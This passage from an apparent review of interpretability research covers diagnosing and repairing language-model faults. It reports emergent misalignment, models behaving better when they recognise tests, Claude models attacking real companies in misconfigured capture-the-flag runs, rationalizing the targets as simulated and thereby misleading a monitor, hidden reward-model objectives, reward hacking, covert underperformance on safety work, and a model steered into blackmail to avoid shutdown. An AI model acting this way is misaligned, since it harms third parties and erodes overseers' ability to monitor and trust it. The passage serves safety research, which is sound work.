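| Batkin's sport | Activate "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Batson's paper | Activate "known" features | Invents an answer |
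| Karpathy's paper | Strongly suppress "known" features | Eventually declines |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known" features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unfamiliar name" features | Still doesn't decline |

The first four results support the diagnosis, but the last one doesn't. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues suspect they have found only part of the mechanism. The diagnosis explains why the model tried to answer, but not why it picked that particular paper. The researchers think the model made a plausible guess, since the paper is famous and Karpathy is known for work on deep learning.

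Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), working outside Anthropic, had already found a similar mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders to identify directions that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or thing, including one for known athletes. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about entities it recognized, or invent facts about entities it didn't. Because two teams found this mechanism, the Haiku result is less likely to be an accident of a few prompts.

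The internal diagnosis predicts that the model will invent papers most often when the author's name is familiar and the requested fact is obscure. That gives developers a reason to sort test questions by how famous the author is. Behavioral testing alone could have measured how often the model invents papers, and it could have revealed this pattern if somebody had thought to sort the questions that way.

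### A bad persona

The Karpathy error concerns one answer at a time, but some faults affect a model's behavior across many subjects. In early 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Ordinary tests could measure how often it happened but couldn't explain why insecure code should affect a model's advice on topics such as earning money.

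In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active. The most important one normally responded to text in the voice of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original model towards this feature made it give misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it made them give fewer.

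This suggests that the model had already learned to represent a certain kind of character from ordinary text, and that the bad examples made that representation more active in its answers rather than teaching it a separate bad habit for every subject. Such a character can have opinions about anything, so the bad examples affected answers on subjects well beyond code.

Reasoning models with the same fault sometimes wrote about playing a "bad boy" persona, which suggested a similar explanation. But the feature was more sensitive than the behavioral score, because it could become more active even when the training data contained too few bad examples to produce any measured misalignment.

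Steering shows that the feature can produce the symptom and that suppressing it helps, but other persona features also contributed, and a label such as "toxic persona" covers a lot of different text. The experiments also don't fully explain why training strengthened this general representation when it could have changed only how the model writes code.

### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognized the tests?

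A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, Anthropic found that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. Anthropic could find these remarks by reading the transcripts, but couldn't tell from them how often the model recognized a test without mentioning it, or whether recognizing a test changed its behavior.

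Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in a model's activations that represented a situation as artificial or as a test. They subtracted these directions while testing the model for harmful behavior. Subtracting one of them raised the rate of misbehavior from 0% to roughly 8%.

This result is uncomfortable for developers because the perfect score depended partly on something other than good behavior. But the model would not necessarily misbehave 8% of the time in real use, because the scenarios were designed to tempt it and subtracting a direction may remove more than its recognition of tests. For example, a direction for "this seems staged" might overlap with one for "this request is suspicious", and losing the second would make the model less careful for a reason unrelated to recognizing tests. Developers can at least subtract unrelated directions of the same size to check whether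 any strong disturbance has this effect.

The model still behaved well in about 92% of the runs. So the experiment supports the claim that recognizing tests contributed to the good score, but it shows little about how the model would act if it were convinced a situation was real.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

That last question became urgent when Claude models attacked real companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents involving four models and seven test runs. Each incident happened during a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it access.

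In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that a simulated employee would regularly install a Python package whose name nobody had registered. The model registered the name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and published malicious code there. Fifteen outside machines installed the code. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

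Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements more or less at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had stopped doing so and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The investigators now wanted to know whether the model's statements matched its internal state.

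They learned most of what they know without looking inside it:

| Method | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning during the incident | It clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of actions |
| Show each tool output by itself to another copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system |
| Tell the model that its answer about possible harm is private | It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13% |
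| Add signs of a real system just before it commits to the attack | It noted that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went outside its sandbox about as often as before |
| State plainly that a host is live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |

The investigators also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. It rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the transcript. The model's answers evidently depended on what it had recently written and done, as well as on the evidence.

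When the model admitted a small chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. At one point it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then, after the follow-up question, called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

A model that has already worked on a plan for hours may interpret new evidence in whatever way lets the plan continue, which may explain some of this. When the investigators inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came afterwards.

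### What did the internals add?

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The template lens, or T-lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the model's state resembles the states in which text usually continues with "perhaps". The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in words.

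T-lens scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a matched comparison. The sentences themselves contained no such hedging. The difference is only about three or four positions in every hundred.

Of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, there were 44 (19%) for which the NLA described something as real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page for Stripe, the payments company, while the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded.

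The NLA descriptions don't establish that the model knew, or had even considered, that it might be about to harm someone. NLAs can produce false descriptions, and even an accurate one could have a less dramatic explanation. The page really was Stripe's, and a model filling in its form would benefit from representing what the page looked like. Anthropic also gives a comparison rate for the T-lens but not for the 44 actions, so it's hard to tell how many such descriptions to expect from an ordinary passage about a website.

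A similar problem affects the evidence that the model was rationalizing. Anthropic applied NLAs to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. It required a signal to cover at least 10 tokens in at least three of five NLA samples, which should remove some of the noise. Of these answers, 103 (4%) met the requirement, with NLA descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may simply have described the text.

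Neither tool tested whether the supposed doubts affected anything. The experiments that changed Mythos 5's behavior altered its transcript rather than intervening on its activations. A stronger test would increase whatever activity the NLA translates as "this is real" and check whether the model then stops, but Anthropic reports no such test. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the internal evidence here is an association.

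Anthropic rightly rates this evidence as weakly suggestive. It says it trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, though both depend on the model to report honestly. "I don't know" answers from an NLA are no safer than those from the model if nobody can check them. The September conclusions about bias and recklessness would probably stand without the internal evidence, since they rest mainly on what the model did when investigators changed what it read.

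The other incidents support this view. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It then spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet was real, decided that it was in a sealed replica and broke into an unrelated company's system. Other copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, while the original had treated only 31% as real. The bias is clear from the text alone, and the model at least partly admitted it every time the investigators asked.

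For that model, the NLAs showed a consistent sign of rationalization at only one point, after it had established that its internet access was real. Anthropic found no evidence of hidden doubts elsewhere in the model's reasoning. The investigators also asked the model 300 times whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 answers but carried on with the task in 210 of these, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalization signal. The investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison makes the result more informative than the one for Mythos 5, although only ten answers had the signal.

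Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote openly that the website was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. Adding evidence that the company was an established business only reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against the site from 69% to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. In this case, the investigators could identify the assumption of permission as the decisive belief by editing the text.

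One reason to examine internals is that a model's written reasoning can mislead the systems meant to catch bad behavior. Anthropic tested a monitor, itself a prompted Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Removing the reasoning was enough here, but it wouldn't help with a model whose actions also looked innocent.

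Lindsey cites such investigations as one reason his team's priorities changed. He writes that they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. The question is also very hard, and Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's account of itself.

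The assessment also did not find a single root cause in training. During training, Mythos 5 had excused risky behavior by saying that a website was simulated, but only in about 0.025% of episodes, and less often as training went on. Anthropic thinks that leaving out some training tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries probably contributed. It reached that view by comparing versions of the model with different training, not by tracing a circuit.

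### Diagnosis by outsiders

All of these investigations began with a fault the developer already knew about. Showing that examining internals can reveal an unknown fault is harder, because a researcher who knows the answer can easily find evidence for it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) addressed this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by not telling the investigators what the fault was.

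Researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The model in the previous section that recommended chocolate for soup comes from the same line of research.

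The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to elicit the objective from the model, and searches of the training data. Because they had the data as well as the weights, we can't attribute all of their success to examining the model's internals. The training documents described the biases that the model had learned to exploit, so a team that found the right documents had most of the answer. With only four teams, differences in skill and luck could also have affected the results. But the audit shows that people who see only a model's replies can miss a trained-in objective that people with more access can find.

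Most outside researchers are in the fourth team's position when they study a leading company's models. This began to change in 2026, when Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the cybersecurity incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

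In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents together hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. As OpenAI's staff tried to understand security breaches that summer, its leaders spoke several times with the interpretability company Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire.

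Goodfire stayed independent and partnered with OpenAI instead. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four groups that would work with the company. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use Goodfire's platform to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. Their main task is to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment, according to passages from the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

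Researchers may be able to diagnose a fault earlier by examining checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training, to see when the fault first appears. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, and describes probes that detect it. The title claims that models know they are cheating, but a probe can't establish that by itself, since a signal can accompany cheating without being knowledge of it. Developers can still use the signal to find suspicious training episodes. In separate work with the research institute Ai2, Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples.

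The placement is less useful to people outside OpenAI who want an independent judgment, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research, by comparison, plans to publish two reports with its conclusions and their limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

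Access is the other point of dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. OpenAI is offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. That is far more than the fourth team had in the hidden-objective audit. However, investigators who must say in advance which data are relevant may never request the data that would reveal an unexpected fault.

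### A known symptom and a narrow question

Apart from the deliberately planted objective, developers learned of these faults from what models said or did. Even the cybersecurity incidents came to light through searches of transcripts. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts revealed three, and in August Anthropic found a fourth among transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Investigators used these searches to decide which runs to examine more closely. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 could behave this badly.

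The most convincing diagnoses also involved a close comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about Karpathy but declined to answer one about Batson, so researchers could look for features that differed between two very similar prompts. OpenAI could compare the same model before and after harmful fine-tuning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers could compare results on the same test with and without one direction. Broader questions, such as "Why does this model hallucinate?" or "Is this model honest?", would have given them far less to compare.

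The investigators tried to determine Mythos 5's state over a run of almost 1,900 actions, during which it called its surroundings simulated nearly throughout. They learned a lot about its behavior by editing the transcript to create comparisons. But they had no run in which they knew that the model privately believed the internet was real, so they couldn't check how such a belief would appear in their tools' output.

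Even the better diagnoses are partial. The "known entity" features don't explain why a strong signal for an unfamiliar name failed to make Haiku decline, and the toxic persona feature doesn't explain every change that harmful fine-tuning makes. Sometimes a developer can measure a symptom but can't diagnose it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

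## Does knowing the mechanism help developers repair or improve a model?

Developers usually want a diagnosis so that they can fix something. Suppose a developer finds that a model refuses the Linux question because certain features represent "kill" as a threat. The developer could edit the weights that produce those features, suppress the features whenever the model runs, or find the training examples that produced the association and retrain without them. A weight edit is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs. Suppression is easy to switch off. Changing the data requires another training run, but it may prevent the fault from forming. Developers can also attempt each repair without understanding the mechanism, so we need to ask how much the understanding helps.

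### Rewriting a fact

The best-known method of editing a fact is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It starts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one position and a few neighboring layers, and measures what share of the lost probability returns, as in ordinary patching.

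If restoring some MLP outputs raised the probability to 0.6, the tracing effect would be 0.599/0.922, or about 0.65. Averaged over many facts, the MLP effects were largest in fairly early layers, so Meng and colleagues edited there.

ROME treats an MLP's second weight matrix W as a lookup table. The hidden activations k that the MLP computes for "Space Needle" are the key, and Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream, is the value. To move the Space Needle to Rome, the method first uses gradients to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key k\* produces v\*:

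W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) qᵀ / (q · k\*),  where q = C⁻¹k\*

The matrix C records which keys tend to occur in ordinary text. If we multiply W′ by k\*, the fraction becomes 1 and the result is v\*, as intended. Any other key k gets the same change multiplied by (q · k)/(q · k\*), which is small if k has little in common with the Space Needle's key. ROME can therefore change one fact while leaving most others almost unchanged.

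Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing identifies the best place to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, and tried to overwrite each fact at nine different layers. Many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but editing those layers worked anyway. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

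ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed a version of the task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing was somewhat informative there, but choosing a good layer without using the tracing results still worked better.

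A likely reason is that causal tracing shows where information is while the model processes a prompt, whereas an edit only has to add a strong enough signal somewhere that later layers will read it. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit can work in many places. An edit elsewhere might have worked just as well, so changing a fact by editing a component is weaker evidence that the component stores the fact than interpretability researchers often claim.

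Even after a successful edit, a model may not update other answers that depend on the new fact. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested edited models on questions that use the new fact as one step. For example, a model edited to name a different British prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. Edited models could usually repeat the new fact but often failed such questions. Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made many edits in sequence with ROME and a related method. The models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, then abruptly broke down. ROME is therefore better suited to testing ideas about how models store facts than to keeping a product up to date.

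### An edit to 0.016% of a model's weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger repair. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, and asked it to make the model better at math without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on a test of following instructions roughly tripled.

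Most of the improvement came from removing an obstacle. On 93% of the problems, the original model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra stopped these loops. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a repetitive version of it. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of text gave a "loop direction" u. Astra then edited 64 columns of the second MLP matrix in each of two layers:

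wⱼ → wⱼ − 6(u · wⱼ)u

Each column wⱼ holds one neuron's output weights. If a neuron used to push the model towards looping by an amount a, the edit changes this to a − 6a = −5a, so the neuron now pushes away from looping. In Astra's tests on training problems, the model scored about 9% before the edit and 55% after. An edit along a random direction gave 12.5%, so finding the loop direction mattered.

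However, Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, showed that developers could have improved the model without such a diagnosis. Simply switching off the model's written reasoning gave a score of 41.0%. Syed also used ordinary gradient training, on the model's own correct answers, to change small sets of weights. With written reasoning on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the scores were:

| Change to the model | MATH-500 |
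|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Astra's edit, about 131,000 weights | 18.9% |
| Training 140 weights chosen by gradient size | 39.0% |
| Training 1,398 weights chosen by gradient size | 42.9% |
| Training 1,398 weights chosen at random | 16.3% |
| Training 139,750 weights chosen at random | 43.4% |

Which weights Syed trained mattered when there were only 1,398 of them, but even randomly chosen weights worked when Syed trained roughly as many as Astra had edited. A developer who changes 131,000 weights and sees an improvement therefore can't conclude that those weights caused the fault.

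The low token limit puts Astra's edit at a disadvantage because the edit lets the model reason at length before it stops. At the original limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's tests and the 1,398-weight edit scored 45.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit raised the score to 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. So Astra and gradient training had each found something useful that the other had missed.

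Like the facts in GPT-J, the loops could be fixed in several places, so a successful repair didn't reveal a unique location for the problem. Astra edited layers 15 and 19, while the core of Syed's edit was in the first three layers. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra repeat the math task three times. It edited layer 23 each time, with gains of 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. The largest gain came from changing only 1,023 numbers, and the smallest from changing more than a million.

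A repair can succeed when its explanation is wrong. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a small model edited its own weights. Changing 16 numbers that control how quickly part of the model forgets earlier text raised its MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 24.2%. Another edit raised its score on grade-school math from 11.8% to 61.0%. The model justified that second edit as undoing a scaling, but it had only reused an average it had read a moment earlier.

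The method did much less where there was no obvious obstacle. Hu and colleagues also tried it on a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which already scored 97.7% on MATH-500. Astra's best candidate edit scored slightly lower, and Astra kept the original weights. It did so in six of the 16 searches they ran. Takehi and colleagues also failed to improve Gemma 3 270M meaningfully at math, because that model rarely loops. These edits are probably better suited to recovering abilities that a fault is hiding than to adding new ones.

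### Steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations each time the model runs. In the simplest version, a researcher averages the activations h over examples that show a behavior and over examples that don't, then adds a multiple of the difference:

v = average h with the behavior − average h without it

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative α weakens it. To remove the component of h along a direction u of length 1, a researcher can instead use h′ = h − (h · u)u. Researchers steered models this way to test the toxic persona and test-recognition diagnoses in the previous section.

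Some weight edits work much like activation steering. Astra's edit adds a multiple of the vector u to the residual stream, and the multiple depends on how active the edited neurons are. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, therefore describes it as activation steering whose strength varies with the input. Part of Syed's edit is even simpler because it acts on a few hidden values that barely change from one token to the next. If such a value has average μ and the edit changes its outgoing weights by Δ, the edit adds nearly the same vector, μΔ, at every position. Syed trained an edit confined to four of these values, then added three fixed vectors to the unedited model instead of using the edit. On 96 problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8% and the edited model scored 42.7%.

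Steering has side effects partly because features overlap. If another feature is read along the direction r, adding αv changes its reading by α(v · r). In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, adding one unit of the Bible direction also lowers the readings for computers and French by half a unit each. A model with thousands of dimensions has much smaller overlaps, but it also has far more features, and researchers often steer with a large α.

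The effect can also vary between inputs. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers identified a refusal feature from chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Choosing a feature to steer is difficult too, because features with similar descriptions can have different effects. In a May 2026 note, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic examined two features that responded to the word "green" and promoted words related to it. When they asked a model for the color of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal color codes, which are used in web design. When they asked for the hex code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

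They then tested whether these later connections could predict which features would work. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with one feature that changed the model's answer to a particular prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means that Opus always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature most strongly, which is the usual evidence for a feature's label and was barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and also adding its later connections improved it to 0.355. Knowing more of the circuit helped, but Opus still often picked the wrong feature. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

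The same approach also helped in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognized the test and refused to take part. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had connections that suggested a role in acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Strengthening that feature made the model attempt blackmail, and strengthening the others did not.

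### Removing an unwanted cue by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method that lets a person use feature descriptions to repair a model. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small Pythia model to tell from a biography whether its subject was a nurse or a professor. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could classify the training data perfectly using gender alone.

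The researchers found 67 sparse autoencoder features that contributed to the classifier's answers. They read examples of what activated each one and judged that 55, such as features for feminine pronouns, were irrelevant to the person's profession. They then set those 55 features to zero.

On new biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the original classifier was right about 62% of the time. Removing the features raised its accuracy to about 88%. Retraining it with the features still removed raised accuracy to about 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The retrained classifier's answers were almost unrelated to gender.

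This is a strong result because the repair required no biographies of male nurses or female professors. But it depends on a person recognizing which features are irrelevant, which is much easier for pronouns than for the subtle cues a large model might use to judge a loan application. The model must also represent the unwanted cue separately from the wanted one, because removing a feature that responded to both nursing and women would damage the model's use of both. *Sparse Feature Circuits* demonstrates the repair on a simple classifier, and a chat model that writes whole paragraphs has many more ways to use the same cue.

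### Which training examples caused the problem?

Repairs to a finished model don't address what taught it the fault. Researchers who look for the responsible examples call this training-data attribution. One approach compares gradients. If a developer trains for one small step on an example z, the weights change by −η∇L(z), where L is the loss and η is the step size. The loss on a test question t then changes by approximately

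−η ∇L(t) · ∇L(z)

If the dot product is positive, training on z made the model better at t. Influence functions refine this estimate by accounting for the effect of the rest of the training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how two researchers used influence functions to investigate which kinds of document taught a model to reason about people's beliefs and emotions. These methods require the training data, which most companies don't publish. Ai2 publishes it for its Olmo models, along with intermediate checkpoints and training recipes.

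Goodfire used this openness for perhaps the most complete published example of an interpretability-based repair. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied Dolci, the dataset that Ai2 uses to teach Olmo which responses people prefer. It has about 260,000 examples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Ai2 trains on these with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. In theory, the best possible result of such training is

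p\_new(y | x) ∝ p\_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here r is the implied reward for giving response y to prompt x, and β limits how far the model can move. The reward includes everything that distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, intended or not. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and are equally good, but one contains a web link. If links add 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, the response with the link becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other.

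To find such accidental lessons before training, Bhalla and colleagues passed the responses through a model and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active. They grouped related features and compared the chosen and rejected responses. For each group of features and each cluster of similar examples, they calculated

Δ = average (chosen − rejected) inside the cluster − average (chosen − rejected) elsewhere

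The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset and so activate more features of every kind. A large Δ predicts that the model will learn to use those features more for that sort of request.

They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on Dolci and checked the predictions. Across the dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the model's features changed. For behaviors tied to particular clusters of prompts, they explained 58%. Some of those clusters contained only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 examples. The 90% figure is impressive, but the same autoencoder measured both the prediction and the outcome, and the test prompts also came from Dolci. We should therefore put more weight on the specific behaviors that the method uncovered.

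The most serious problem was that preference training made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, even as it improved their general abilities. The researchers traced part of this change to individual examples. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one example whose prompt is set in a fictional world without ethics, where the user asks a rogue AI to find a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected response refuses. After training on such examples, a model tried to comply when a user asked about making a pistol fully automatic for a "thriller novel", a request it had refused before.

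Other findings were behaviors that few people would think to test for. The trained model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, which would have been easy to miss because a general test of flattery had shown little change. It added links to answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all the links were invented. It also more readily wrote a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

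### Testing the fixes

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted behavior:

- **Filtering** removes the responsible examples, or just the responsible words.
- **Reward shaping** replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response shows the behavior. In the example with links, a penalty of λs = 0.2 would cancel the accidental reward.
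- **Steering during training** adds the behavior's direction to the activations, so that the model has less reason to learn it. The researchers remove the direction afterwards.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the behavior during training. The model can attribute the behavior to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.

The researchers first tested the four methods on a fault they had planted. They altered 5% of the training examples so that the responses mentioned goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers on one set of tests. All four methods greatly reduced these mentions.

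For the real loss of safety, the researchers tested four Llama and Olmo models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, and it kept much of the improvement in general ability. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit, so they dropped it. Oddly, steering towards refusal during training made the trained models less responsive to the refusal direction, perhaps because they had learned to counteract it. Steering worked better when the researchers applied it to the rejected responses.

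Here too, when the researchers tried to reduce only one kind of formatting, such as bold text or emoji, the others usually declined as well. Sparse autoencoder features were more precise than simple probes but removed less of the targeted formatting. This may be because the autoencoder had split "bold" into several narrower features and the researchers had used only some of them.

The behaviors tied to particular prompts were the hardest to repair. The best fixes reduced all four that the researchers tried to change, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and invented links still remained above their earlier level. Removing the examples of strange fan fiction didn't fully prevent the model from learning to write it. The researchers then found a larger set of similar stories in an earlier stage of training, so the model already had the behavior, and other examples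 may have encouraged it. Removing the examples known to teach a behavior may therefore not remove the behavior.

An earlier Goodfire study of OLMo 2 7B had more success with a single harmful behavior. A probe flagged the training examples that seemed responsible, and retraining without them reduced the behavior by 63%. Keeping those examples but swapping the chosen and rejected responses reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed.

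None of this work required a circuit. The features helped researchers interpret a dataset too large to read in full, and the training experiments then showed whether their interpretation was correct. Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire as saying that the team could change one part of the training process and compare the result with an official Olmo checkpoint instead of guessing which part was responsible.

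### Has interpretability improved model design?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts gives several counterexamples to the claim that interpretability has contributed little to the major advances in AI, a criticism he calls unfair. In one, from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the layers of a leading image classifier responded to. They saw that its first layer captured very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that it sampled the image too sparsely. They used smaller filters, sampled more densely and got a more accurate classifier.

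Potts also mentions induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Their discovery led researchers to build the same ability into H3 and BASED, two alternatives to the standard transformer. Researchers also found that some image transformers stored information about the whole picture in unimportant patches of background. They improved these models by adding a few spare tokens, called registers, to hold that information instead.

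In each of these cases, researchers learned something about a network's internals that suggested a particular change, and the improvement was real. But Potts also counts as interpretability the informal analysis behind better attention mechanisms and better ways to represent word order. Under a definition that broad, almost any careful engineering is interpretability, and the critics could hardly be right. Their complaint is stronger against the newer methods this report mostly discusses, because none of Potts's examples involves a sparse autoencoder or a circuit that changed the design of a leading chat model.

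Potts is less confident about safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behavior, found the causes by ordinary analysis and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without identifying any circuit. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. The work on Dolci comes closer, since researchers used a model's features to find a loss of safety in a realistic dataset and then largely prevented it. They also used those features to find flattery that standard tests had missed, but they couldn't remove it.

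## When do simpler methods tell developers as much?

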